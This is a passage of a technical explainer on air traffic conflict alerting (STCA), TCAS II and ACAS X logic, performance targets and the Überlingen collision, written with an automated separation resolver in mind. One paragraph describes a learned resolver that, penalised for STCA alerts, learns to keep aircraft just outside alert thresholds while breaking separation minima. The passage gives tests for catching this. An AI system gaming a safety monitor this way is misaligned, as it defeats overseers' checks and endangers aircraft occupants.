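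|---|---|---|
| 161 s | 30 NM | The pair passes the coarse filter |
| 118 s | 22 NM | The main test records its first hit |
| 110 s | 21 NM | The third hit arrives, but the infringement is still too far ahead |
| 88 s | 17 NM | The controller receives the alert |
| 24 s | 5 NM | The aircraft lose separation if nobody has acted |
| 0 s | 2 NM | The aircraft are at their closest |

Straight-line prediction works badly for some pairs of aircraft. Two aircraft at the same level, 4.5 NM apart and closing at 20 knots, have already lost 5 NM separation but would take four and a half minutes to reach a 3 NM threshold. Some systems therefore add a test of current distance. Others predict an aircraft's path through a turn, which helps when one aircraft is turning towards another but requires reliable turn data.

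### Warning time and nuisance alerts

EUROCONTROL defines a nuisance alert as one that follows the system's rules correctly but is inappropriate for the operation. A false alert does not correspond to any situation that needs attention. Radar reflections can cause false alerts, and so can a tracker that shows one aircraft as two.

A short-term conflict alert (STCA) system that looks further ahead or uses wider thresholds gives controllers more warning, but it also flags more aircraft that would have stayed apart anyway, because small turns and changes in climb rate are enough to make a straight-line prediction wrong. Engineers therefore often set the thresholds below the separation minima, at perhaps 2.5 to 4.5 NM horizontally in en-route airspace and 500 to 750 ft vertically where the minimum is 1,000 ft, so the absence of an alert does not prove that aircraft are separated. If all the horizontal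 thresholds were 4 NM, a resolver could repeatedly let aircraft pass 4.5 NM apart at the same level without triggering an alert, although each pass would break the 5 NM minimum.

The most common nuisance alert involves an aircraft that is about to level off. Suppose airliner C is climbing at 2,000 ft per minute to its cleared level, FL 340, and will pass under A, which is at FL 350. The vertical threshold is 700 ft. As C passes FL 320, a straight-line prediction has it reaching FL 343, 700 ft below A, in 69 seconds. If A will be within 4 NM at that time, the 70-second setting produces an alert. C then levels off at FL 340, with the required 1,000 ft between them.

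If STCA uses the cleared level, it can end the predicted climb at FL 340 and suppress the alert. This can reduce the number of alerts by as much as 90%, depending on the traffic and the settings. But if C fails to level off, STCA gives no alert until C has climbed through FL 340, only 30 seconds before it reaches A's level. Without the cleared level, STCA would have alerted the controller from about FL 320, 90 seconds before C reached A's level. A controller who enters the wrong level, or forgets to update it, can also delay an alert.

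Many modern transponders send the level that the crew has selected on the autopilot. If C's crew selects FL 360 by mistake, STCA can predict a climb through A's level while C is still well below it. The system can also compare the selected level with the cleared one and show the controller any difference. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes a system from 2013 that uses selected level and turn data to make alerts more accurate and reduce nuisance alerts. But the selected level shows only what the crew intends, so it cannot reveal an altimeter error.

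Some systems instead calculate whether a normal manoeuvre would still solve the conflict. They allow perhaps 50 to 70 seconds for the controller and crew to react, then model one aircraft levelling off or turning. If this would leave enough distance, STCA delays the alert for another cycle. This method also suppresses many level-off alerts, but it assumes that people will react in time.

### Rules and performance targets

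ICAO's rules for short-term conflict alert (STCA) are in section 15.7.2 of Doc 4444, in the chapter *Procedures Related to Emergencies, Communication Failure and Contingencies* (2016). After an alert about a controlled flight, the controller must assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, act to protect or restore separation. Local instructions must state which flights and airspace STCA covers, how alerts appear, and in general terms what triggers them and how much warning they give. They must also state where and when staff may suppress alerts, and what procedures then apply. Controllers should have to file an incident report only if aircraft infringed a separation minimum.

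ICAO also recommends that authorities keep electronic records of all alerts and analyse whether each was justified. Statistics on justified alerts can show weaknesses in airspace design or procedures. The section sets no minimum warning time and no limit on nuisance alerts.

EUROCONTROL's guidelines for short-term conflict alert (STCA) are voluntary, and their 17 numbered requirements also set no numerical targets. The three-part guidelines update documents from 2007 and 2008 but keep the same minimum requirements. When the geometry permits, warnings must come early enough for every step from the controller recognising the alert to the aircraft completing its manoeuvre. Nuisance and false alerts must stay at an "effective minimum", which depends on local conditions. EUROCONTROL accepts that no system will give adequate warning of every relevant conflict, especially after a sudden manoeuvre.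 The system must also notify controllers and supervisors when STCA is unavailable. This matters because STCA was degraded during the Überlingen collision of 2002.

Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *PASS Final report*, proposed numerical targets after a study for EUROCONTROL. They classified conflicts by how much of the separation minima would remain if no controller intervened. A "major" infringement leaves less than 50%, a "significant" one less than 80%, and a "minor" one less than 100%. The targets depend on whether a centre uses STCA mainly to prevent collisions or also to protect separation:

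| Strategy | Minimum share of infringements with an alert | Alerts that count as a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal: mainly prevent collisions | 95% of major or worse | Those for significant, minor or no infringement |
| Intermediate | 95% of major or worse, 80% of significant | Those for minor or no infringement |
| Conservative: also protect separation | 95% of major or worse, 80% of significant, 50% of minor | Those for no infringement |

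Under each strategy, alerts should occur in fewer than 80% of the situations that do not need one. This limit is stricter than it sounds, because the researchers derived it from simulated close encounters, and close encounters are a small part of all traffic. They also wanted fewer than 20% of alerts to come less than 20 seconds before the kind of infringement the centre aimed to prevent. Under these definitions, two centres can count the same alert differently, so their published nuisance rates are hard to compare unless both state their strategy.

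### Alert rates and controllers' responses

Aveneau and colleagues also examined 180 real events in which STCA, TCAS or both issued alerts. Air traffic service providers in France, Switzerland and Germany supplied data from 2007 and 2008, and the researchers added public reports from five other countries. The sample overrepresents serious incidents, so its averages do not describe ordinary alerts.

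On average, STCA gave 26 seconds of warning before a loss of separation in en-route airspace and 20 seconds in approach airspace. Controllers did not react to about 14% of alerts. When they did, they gave the first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert on average, and often instructed the second aircraft 10 seconds later. Pilots usually took about another 10 seconds to respond.

In the example, the alert comes 64 seconds before A and B lose separation. If these delays mean that B starts to descend 20 seconds after the alert, at 1,500 ft per minute, it is 1,000 ft below A after another 40 seconds, four seconds before they come within 5 NM. With only 26 seconds of warning, B would have descended 150 ft when they came within 5 NM, and they would lose separation. B would still be 750 ft below A at their closest point. An alert can therefore help prevent a collision even when it comes too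 late to preserve the separation minimum.

The researchers then simulated STCA on a set of conflicts equivalent to several years of European traffic. All the configurations alerted controllers to the worst conflicts at similar rates. In less severe conflicts, systems with a liberal strategy produced up to 100 times fewer alerts than the others. Optional features, such as using cleared or selected levels, cut nuisance alerts by a factor of 3 to about 50. STCA reduced separation infringements at least fivefold, except under the liberal strategy. That reduction depends on the simulation's assumption that controllers and pilots always respond after a fixed delay, whereas some real controllers did not respond at all.

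More recent figures come from COOPANS, a control system shared by Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia. *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns* (Kearney, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites Irish data from 2016 in which STCA produced 61% of all activated alerts, and gives a false-alert figure of 12%. If "false" has EUROCONTROL's meaning, this figure excludes nuisance alerts and understates how often STCA interrupted controllers unnecessarily.

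Controllers may come to distrust a system that gives frequent nuisance alerts, or become complacent if they trust it too much. EUROCONTROL also warns that people tend to look for information that supports decisions they have already made. This bias may cause a controller to miss a conflict and then overlook the reason for the alert.

### When a resolver and STCA share inputs

EUROCONTROL describes STCA as adding "independent alerting logic" to the controller's work, but much of the data is not independent, because STCA normally uses the same surveillance tracks as the controller's display. STCA is still useful to a human controller because distraction, forgetting an aircraft and misjudging its path, which are among the most likely human failures, do not affect the tracks or the alert software.

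An automated resolver does not get distracted, but bad data or faulty software can make it fail, and the same fault may disable STCA:

- If B's transponder reports FL 340 while B is actually at FL 350 with A, both programs calculate a vertical distance of 1,000 ft. The resolver takes no action and STCA gives no alert.
- If the resolver clears C to FL 340 but the crew hears FL 360, a shared trajectory predictor will make C level off at FL 340 in both programs. STCA will not warn the controller until C has climbed through that level.
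- If both programs use the same code to select pairs for checking, an error that drops a pair removes it from both. A shared server can also stop both at once.

Such common causes weaken STCA as a backup just as they weaken TCAS. Suppose STCA normally misses 5% of the conflicts that need an alert. If 30% of the resolver's failures come from a fault that also prevents the alert, STCA will miss about a third of the resolver's failures. STCA remains useful because it still detects most failures with other causes, such as a badly chosen heading based on correct tracks. But a developer cannot use its ordinary detection rate to estimate how many of the resolver's failures it would catch.

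Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving STCA its own tracker, prediction code and computer. STCA could also use radar measurements instead of the positions aircraft broadcast, and the selected level sent by the aircraft instead of the cleared level recorded by the resolver. These changes cost money, and removing the cleared level may bring back many nuisance alerts. Even a separate tracker would not detect a wrong altitude if it used the same transponder report. Testers therefore need to feed both programs wrong altitudes, frozen tracks and missing clearances, and count how often the resolver and STCA fail together.

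Training can create a further dependence between a learned resolver and STCA. If developers penalise the resolver for each STCA alert, it may learn to keep aircraft just outside the alert thresholds instead of respecting the separation minimum. STCA would then give few alerts for the resolver's mistakes. Developers can check for this by measuring actual separation in tests and by adding an alert that has different rules and was not used in training.

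Someone who only supervises a resolver may also react to the alert more slowly than the 10-second average, which comes from controllers who were already directing the traffic. The supervisor may first have to work out what the resolver was trying to do. If this doubled the reaction time to 20 seconds in the example with 64 seconds of warning, B would be only 850 ft below A when they came within 5 NM, and the aircraft would lose separation.

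## Airborne collision avoidance: TCAS II and ACAS X

TCAS II gives its instructions directly to the crew, whereas a short-term conflict alert goes to the controller, who still has to call the crew. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). In 1956, the American scientist John Morrel proposed its central idea, which is to measure danger by the time left until two aircraft are closest instead of by the distance between them. A month after he published the idea, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and 128 people died. Early prototypes gave too many false alarms in busy airspace, and the US Congress made TCAS II compulsory only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

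### One encounter, second by second

Suppose airliners A and B are again crossing at right angles at FL 350 and 480 knots, but this time they are heading for the same point and the controller has not intervened. A is 50 ft above B, an ordinary difference between two aircraft at the same level. Both carry the current version of TCAS II, version 7.1.

B's transponder transmits its unique address once a second. A's TCAS receives the address and interrogates B on 1,030 MHz, and B's transponder replies on 1,090 MHz. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply arrives, as secondary radar does. The reply contains B's altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft. TCAS interrogates distant aircraft every five seconds and closer ones every second. It uses successive replies to calculate how fast the aircraft are closing in range and altitude. Its antenna also measures B's bearing, but too roughly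 to choose a turn, so TCAS II only issues instructions to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

TCAS has to track aircraft reliably out to 14 NM. A and B are that far apart 74 seconds before they would collide. The designers allowed for a traffic density of 24 aircraft within 5 NM, according to the FAA's 2011 introduction to version 7.1. TCAS units share their frequencies with ground radars, so each unit counts the other units nearby and transmits less when there are many.

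The time to closest approach is called tau:

tau = range / closing speed

A and B close at 679 knots, so at 10 NM tau is 53 seconds. This formula fails when aircraft close slowly. If one aircraft drifts towards another at 20 knots, tau does not fall to 35 seconds until they are only 0.19 NM (360 m) apart, and a small turn could then cause a collision almost at once. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau:

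modified tau = (range − DMOD² / range) / closing speed

DMOD, the safety distance used to calculate modified tau, is 1.1 NM for resolution advisories at A's altitude. In the slow case, modified tau reaches 35 seconds at a range of 1.2 NM. At a closing speed of 679 knots, using modified tau triggers the advisory only about one second earlier.

The thresholds depend on altitude through a setting called the sensitivity level. Near airports, aircraft fly more slowly and closer together, so TCAS waits longer before it alerts the crew:

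| Own altitude | Sensitivity level | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | DMOD | Altitude threshold | Vertical distance sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 2 | 20 s | None | None | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 3 | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to FL 50 | 4 | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| FL 50 to FL 100 | 5 | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 600 ft | 350 ft |
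| FL 100 to FL 200 | 6 | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| FL 200 to FL 420 | 7 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 ft | 600 ft |
| Above FL 420 | 7 | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 800 ft | 700 ft |

The last three columns apply to resolution advisories. TCAS issues one only if B passes both a range test and an altitude test in the same one-second cycle. The range test uses modified tau. B passes the altitude test if the aircraft are already within the altitude threshold or will reach the same altitude within a set time. A and B are 50 ft apart vertically, so B passes the altitude test from the start.

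About 49 seconds before the closest point, at 9.2 NM, both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. About 36 seconds before the closest point, at 6.8 NM, the aircraft meet the range test for a resolution advisory.

A's TCAS now models two manoeuvres, a climb and a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. It assumes that the crew starts to respond after five seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of *g*. A climb would take A about 735 ft higher by the closest point. Because A already has a 50 ft margin above B, climbing gives more vertical distance than descending, and more than the 600 ft target at this level. TCAS gives priority to a manoeuvre that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude, provided it gives enough distance.

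A's crew hears "Climb, climb". At the same time, A's TCAS sends a message to B's that amounts to "do not pass above", so B's TCAS selects a descent. Usually one system declares the threat slightly before the other. If both declare it simultaneously and select the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection.

If both crews respond as modelled, the aircraft are 600 ft apart about 18 seconds after the advisories. Both systems can then weaken their instructions to "Level off, level off", and A and B pass roughly 800 to 900 ft apart. TCAS has prevented the collision, but the aircraft have lost separation because they were only about 200 ft apart vertically when they came within 5 NM of each other.

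In the earlier version of this encounter, A and B were going to pass 2 NM apart at the same level. TCAS has a filter that suppresses a resolution advisory when it can reliably estimate that the horizontal miss distance will exceed DMOD. The crews would probably have received only a traffic advisory, despite the loss of separation. The absence of resolution advisories is therefore poor evidence that a resolver keeps aircraft separated.

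### When one crew does the opposite

Suppose a controller tells B's crew to climb, and they do so at 1,500 ft per minute while A climbs on its advisory. The aircraft rise together, still 50 ft apart. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse its advice when two aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other in this way. Engineers corrected the fault in version 7.1 after a near-collision in Japan in 2001 and the Überlingen collision of 2002.

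Version 7.1 detects that B is not following its advisory and tells A's crew, who are complying, "Descend, descend NOW". It also changes B's advisory to match B's climb. This reversal can come from 10 seconds after the first advisory until 4 seconds before the closest point. TCAS is designed for crews to start responding within 2.5 seconds, with an acceleration of a third of *g*. If the reversal comes at the first opportunity, 26 seconds before the closest point, A passes about 1,000 ft below B. If it comes with 10 seconds left, the distance is only about 200 ft.

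### Where TCAS stays silent

Because an instruction to descend would be dangerous near the ground, TCAS stops issuing "Increase descent" below 1,550 ft above the ground, "Descend" below 1,100 ft and all resolution advisories below 1,000 ft. Below 500 ft it no longer announces traffic advisories aloud. Each limit is 100 ft higher for a climbing aircraft and 100 ft lower for a descending one, so that advisories do not switch on and off repeatedly as an aircraft flies over hills. On a normal approach at 140 knots, a crew receives no resolution advisories for about the last 70 seconds before landing.

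Terrain and wind shear warnings also take priority over resolution advisories. TCAS withdraws any advisory while such a warning lasts and issues none for 10 seconds afterwards. EUROCONTROL notes that jamming or spoofing of satellite navigation can cause false terrain warnings and so suppress advisories. If a resolver relies on satellite positions, the same interference could both give it wrong positions and suppress TCAS advisories on the aircraft involved.

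### The advisory comes before the controller

ICAO requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against it. A crew that receives a contrary instruction answers "Unable, TCAS RA". Pilots must follow the advisory even if they think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one. The FAA booklet, however, allows a crew not to respond if it has definitely identified the threat by sight and can assure separation.

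Section 15.7.3 of Doc 4444, *Air Traffic Management (PANS-ATM)* (2016), sets out the controller's duties. The controller must not change the path of an aircraft that is following an advisory until the pilot reports "Clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from any other aircraft that its manoeuvre directly affects. Responsibility returns when the controller acknowledges a report that the crew has resumed its clearance. If the crew is still returning to its clearance, the controller can instead issue a new one, and responsibility returns once the crew acknowledges it.

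These rules cause two difficulties for a resolver. First, responsibility ends as soon as the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, even if nobody on the ground knows yet. Some states send advisories automatically to the controller's display, but ICAO has no procedures for using this information. TCAS broadcasts the advisory when it begins, but older units repeat the broadcast only every eight seconds. A ground station that missed the first broadcast would not receive the next until A and B were 1.5 NM closer, and the resolver could meanwhile issue a contrary instruction.

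Second, some advisories end without the words "Clear of conflict". This happens when TCAS loses track of the threat, when a terrain warning interrupts it, or when the aircraft descends below the altitude limit. Software that waited only for the phrase might never resume control of the aircraft, so it also needs a procedure for asking the crew. In the meantime, it has to keep separating all the unaffected aircraft.

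### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Experts wrote TCAS II's rules by hand and revised them as problems appeared. In 2009 the FAA began funding ACAS X, in which a computer calculates the best advisory for each situation in advance. The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action taken and chance.

In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a state consists of tau, the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the advisory now in force. The designers assign a very high cost to a near mid-air collision and lower costs to advisories, reversals and other disruptions. For each state and action, the computer then calculates:

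cost of an action = immediate cost + average, over all possible next states, of the lowest cost available from each

It starts at the closest point, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one second at a time. This is called dynamic programming.

An invented example shows why the method can favour waiting. Suppose a near mid-air collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries 100. In one state, "Climb" leaves a 0.1% chance of a near mid-air collision, so its expected penalty is 100 + 10 = 110. If the system waits a second, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will begin to level off, which leads to a state with an expected penalty of 20, and a 10% chance that it will keep coming, which leads to a state with an expected penalty of 400. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 18 + 40 = 58, so the system issues no advisory. If the chance that the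 aircraft will keep coming rises to 40%, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 172 and "Climb" becomes the better choice.

The computer does all this during development and stores the results in a large table. In flight, a tracker estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft and represents the uncertainty in those estimates by spreading the probability over several possible states. About once a second, the system looks up the costs for these states, combines them, and adds further costs for matters such as low altitude and coordination with the other aircraft. It then selects the action with the lowest total cost.

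The ACAS Xa table does not change in flight and the system uses no random numbers, so the same inputs always produce the same advisory. Authorities can therefore test the exact logic that aircraft will carry, and assess each new table as a new version. A learned resolver has the same advantage if its developers freeze it before use. If it kept learning from live traffic, each update would replace the program that had been tested.

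Katz et al. (2025), in a review of aircraft collision avoidance, count ACAS X and TCAS among the solutions that regulators have validated and accepted. The ACAS X table is still harder to inspect than the TCAS rules, because an engineer can check whether a rule makes sense but cannot judge millions of costs one by one. The table is also optimal only for the traffic model and costs that the designers chose. If real pilots level off less reliably than modelled pilots, the system may wait too long to issue an alert.

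### Versions, standards and carriage

| System | Intended aircraft | Technical standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II version 7.1 | Airliners and other large aircraft | DO-185B (2008) | In wide use |
| ACAS Xa | The same | DO-385A (2023) | ICAO and the EU accept it in place of TCAS II |
| ACAS Xo | Aircraft with Xa in special operations, such as close parallel approaches | DO-385A (2023) | Approved in Europe in March 2025, but without operating rules |
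| ACAS Xu | Large uncrewed aircraft | DO-386 (2020) | Not approved in European airspace as of April 2025 |
| ACAS sXu | Small uncrewed aircraft | DO-396 (2022) | Not approved in European airspace as of April 2025 |

The standards in the table come from RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*, the provisions for ACAS Xa and Xo applied from 3 November 2022. They came after evaluations that used the same safety simulation as the studies of TCAS version 7.1.

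The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) amended the carriage rules. Since 10 March 2025, civil aeroplanes in Europe with a crew on board must carry TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa if they weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. A month after the change, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still lacked approval and manufacturers had given no firm dates. The United States still allows older versions of TCAS II in some airspace. A resolver that enters service in the next few years will therefore deal mostly with TCAS II, and its developers will have to plan for a mixture of systems.

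ACAS Xa coordinates its advisories with TCAS II and uses nearly the same spoken instructions. It can also use the positions that aircraft broadcast through ADS-B, but only after checking them by direct interrogation. If a position fails the check, the system reverts to its own measurements. This protects it from a false broadcast that a resolver on the ground might accept.

ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and can combine the two. Its climb advisories use a rate of 1,000 ft per minute instead of 1,500, because many uncrewed aircraft climb slowly. An onboard radar can detect aircraft that have no transponder. The aircraft may carry out an advisory without waiting for its remote pilot.

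ACAS Xu also has a "remain well clear" function, which suggests earlier manoeuvres to avoid the need for a resolution advisory. EUROCONTROL calls this a form of separation provision, so ACAS Xu serves two of ICAO's layers. A fault in its tracker could therefore defeat both. Researchers have compressed the ACAS Xu table into neural networks, which are harder to verify.

### How much protection TCAS gives

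Near mid-air collisions are too rare for analysts to measure the effect of TCAS by counting them, so they use an encounter model, which generates large numbers of artificial but realistic close encounters. They simulate each encounter with and without TCAS to calculate the risk ratio.

The FAA reported in 2011 that this ratio was below 0.1 in its safety studies, so fewer than 10 near mid-air collisions happen with TCAS for every 100 that would happen without it. TCAS itself causes some of those that still happen. The studies assume that altitude reports are accurate, that crews respond in the way the logic was designed for, and that the other aircraft does not manoeuvre in a way that makes the advisory ineffective.

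ICAO's Annex 10 sets maximum ratios for the logic under a standard encounter model. The limit is 0.18 if the other aircraft has no avoidance system, 0.04 if both aircraft have one and both crews respond, and 0.32 if the other aircraft has one but its crew does not respond. The limit is higher for an unresponsive crew than for an aircraft with no system because the unresponsive crew's TCAS has already selected one direction, which restricts the responding crew's choice.

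Real crews respond less well than simulated ones. In a study published in 2022, EUROCONTROL classified pilots' responses to initial advisories that required action and lasted at least eight seconds. It used radar data it had collected over 12 months in the late 2010s, covering just over 9 million flight hours in the busiest part of Europe. Pilots had followed only 55% of the advisories correctly after eight seconds, and 54% after twelve. In the other cases, they responded too weakly, too strongly or in the opposite direction, or did not respond.

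A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that 55% of crews respond perfectly, that the rest do nothing, and that crews behave independently. Against an aircraft without a system, the limit of 0.18 becomes:

0.55 × 0.18 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.55

If both aircraft have TCAS, the figure is:

0.55² × 0.04 + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.32 + 0.45² × 1 = 0.37

These figures are probably too pessimistic, since a weak or excessive response often still helps, and crews may react better when a collision really is close. A response in the opposite direction to the advisory, however, increases the risk. The calculation still shows that a low ratio from a simulation with perfect pilots is weak evidence of protection in service.

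Better design can improve responses to advisories. Older versions of TCAS II used the alert "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell crews to climb or descend more slowly, and a study of French airspace found 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which the crew did the opposite. Version 7.1 uses "Level off, level off" instead. Many newer Airbus aircraft can fly the advisory on autopilot. In September 2021, 31% of the A320 family and 33% of A330s operated with this function.

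On some flights, TCAS cannot give resolution advisories. In the European data, it was out of service on about 1.4% of flights, and on another 0.6% the crew had selected a mode that gives only traffic advisories, probably by mistake in most cases.

The evidence for ACAS Xa still comes from simulation. On a large set of recorded American radar tracks, its alerts came on average within three seconds of those from TCAS II. It generally alerted earlier in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones. The history of TCAS is a reason for caution about such results. Radar analysis had suggested that 90% of TCAS advisories would need an altitude change of less than 300 ft. The FAA found that aircraft in service often moved much further and disrupted controllers' traffic, which led to the redesign in version 7.0.

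### How often advisories are unnecessary

The European study recorded 1,242 initial resolution advisories in 1,072 encounters, or about one advisory every 7,250 flight hours. Traffic advisories are far more common: airlines' flight data showed one about every 14 short- and medium-haul flights.

In more than two-thirds of European resolution advisories, the aircraft had not lost separation when the advisory began. Such an advisory can still be justified, because TCAS has to act before the aircraft are close. Above FL 100, ICAO classes an advisory as a nuisance unless, without TCAS, the aircraft would at some moment have been less than 2 NM apart horizontally and less than 750 ft apart vertically. Below FL 100, the horizontal limit is 1.2 NM. Only later analysis can show whether an advisory was a nuisance, so crews have to treat every advisory as real.

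Most advisories occur within the last 2,000 ft before an aircraft levels off at its cleared altitude, and "Level off" made up 64% of initial advisories in the European data. EUROCONTROL reports that 53.6% of these "Level off" advisories came at vertical rates above 2,000 ft per minute. This conflicts with its figure of 16.9% for all advisories, because the "Level off" advisories above that rate would alone make up 34% of the total. On either figure, rapid climbs and descents triggered many advisories that a slower approach to the cleared level could have avoided.

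### How correct separation can trigger an advisory

Suppose a resolver correctly clears airliner C to climb to FL 340, where it will pass 1,000 ft beneath A. C climbs at 3,000 ft per minute, and its track crosses A's. TCAS does not use cleared levels, so it projects C's climb straight through A's level.

At this altitude, C's TCAS can issue an advisory when C is 35 seconds from A's level, or 1,750 ft below it. C is then passing 33,250 ft, with 750 ft left to climb. If the range test passes at the same moment, the crew hears "Level off, level off", although A is still about 6.8 NM away. The aircraft have not infringed either the 5 NM or the 1,000 ft minimum, and would not have done so if C had continued to FL 340.

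The advisory can then create a real conflict. With a standard response, C stops climbing at about 33,650 ft. Suppose the resolver's plan required C to reach FL 340 before airliner E passed underneath at FL 330. C is now only about 650 ft above E's level. The resolver is not allowed to change C's path during the advisory, so it has to move E if there is time.

At 1,500 ft per minute, C would have been only 875 ft below A's level when 35 seconds remained. It would therefore have levelled off at FL 340 before the test could pass. The critical vertical closing rate for two aircraft at levels 1,000 ft apart follows from the thresholds:

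critical rate = 1,000 ft / advisory time

This gives about 1,700 ft per minute between FL 200 and FL 420, 2,000 between FL 100 and FL 200, and 2,400 between FL 50 and FL 100. ICAO recommends that crews who know of traffic at the next level slow their climb or descent to 1,500 ft per minute or less for the last 1,000 ft. But if one aircraft climbs and the other descends towards adjacent levels, each at 1,500 ft per minute, they close at 3,000 ft per minute and can still trigger an advisory.

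Pilots must obey a controller's instruction to keep a specified vertical rate. If a resolver assigns 2,500 ft per minute or more to clear a crossing quickly, the crew therefore cannot slow its climb or descent. Many newer Airbus aircraft have a function that automatically reduces the vertical rate after a traffic advisory, so the crew may have to intervene to keep the assigned rate.

A designer can limit vertical closing rates near the cleared level, or start the climb earlier so that a lower rate is enough. Either change may delay other traffic, and the limit is needed only when the aircraft will also be close horizontally. Testers should run the resolver's flight paths through the actual TCAS logic and count the advisories. This count should be separate from the separation tests, in which TCAS does not count towards the result. Testers also need to repeat the advisory count with ACAS Xa,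 which has no fixed 35-second threshold and may alert in encounters where TCAS II does not.

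## What happens when separation is lost: the Überlingen and Washington collisions

Most losses of separation end without harm, either because the aircraft were never going to hit each other or because a controller, a crew or TCAS acted in time. Analysts grade these events by severity to pick out the few dangerous ones.

Many European control centres use EUROCONTROL's Risk Analysis Tool, which combines two scores. The first rates the risk of collision, based on how much of the separation minimum remained and how fast the aircraft were closing. The second rates how well people and systems controlled the event, based on whether the controller noticed the conflict, had a workable plan and carried it out, whether STCA and TCAS worked, and whether the crews responded correctly. The total puts the event in class A (serious), B (major), C (significant) or E (no effect on safety). Class D is for events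 with too little information to grade.

Suppose airliners A and B pass 2 NM apart at the same level because nobody has noticed the conflict. They keep 40% of the 5 NM minimum while closing at 680 knots, and only luck prevents a collision, so the collision score and the control score are both bad. If a controller notices the conflict late and turns B just enough to produce the same 2 NM, the collision score hardly changes but the control score improves. Analysts could grade a resolver this way too, because the control score follows the steps of separation provision. A resolver that relied on luck would get a worse grade than one that corrected its mistake, even if the aircraft passed at the same distance.

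The FAA looks most closely at losses of separation in which the aircraft kept less than about two-thirds of the required distance. In its 2012 fiscal year, it recorded about 4,400 losses and rated 41 of them, just under 1%, as high-risk. These totals are hard to compare between years and countries because they depend on how an authority finds the events. If software starts detecting losses that people used to report voluntarily, the count can rise without an increase in danger.

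The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) examined encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters on two routes around Washington's Reagan National Airport from January 2018 to February 2025. The aircraft came within 1,000 ft of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 ft 348 times, or about once a week. One encounter in that period ended in a collision. Many of the others would not count as losses of separation, because the pilots were keeping apart by sight and no minimum distance applied. Statistics on losses of separation can therefore miss a danger that is clear from position data.

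### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They collided at night near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and everyone on board died. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that part of German airspace under an agreement between the two countries' air traffic services. The German accident investigators reconstructed the events in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

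| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 321 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich at FL 360. The Boeing has just reached the same level, 64 NM away |
| 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
| 116 | Karlsruhe begins trying to telephone Zurich |
| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent by the Tupolev would preserve vertical separation |
| 50 | Both crews receive a TCAS traffic advisory |
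| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev begins to descend |
| 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
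| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

Planning had not removed the conflict. Both aircraft had clearances to fly directly to points further ahead, so their paths no longer matched Zurich's paper flight strips, which showed no common crossing point. The controller could have found the conflict by comparing the strips with the radar display. After the Tupolev's first call, he had more than three and a half minutes to give an ordinary instruction to descend that would have kept the aircraft properly separated.

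The controller was working alone because the other controller on duty had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, 20 minutes before the collision. Managers had tolerated this night-time practice for years. An assistant was present but was not qualified to control traffic. The controller was doing the work of both the planning and the radar controller, along with some of the supervisor's duties. When a delayed Airbus arrived for the nearby airport of Friedrichshafen, he had to handle it on another radio frequency from an adjacent workstation, whose display used a different scale. He had been involved in a loss of separation in May 2001, also while working without a colleague to check the traffic.

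Technicians were changing the sector layout that night and had put the radar display into a fallback mode. The display still showed the aircraft but no longer matched new ones to their flight plans automatically. The minimum separation rose from 5 to 7 NM. The visual part of the short-term conflict alert also stopped working, and nobody had explained this clearly to the controller.

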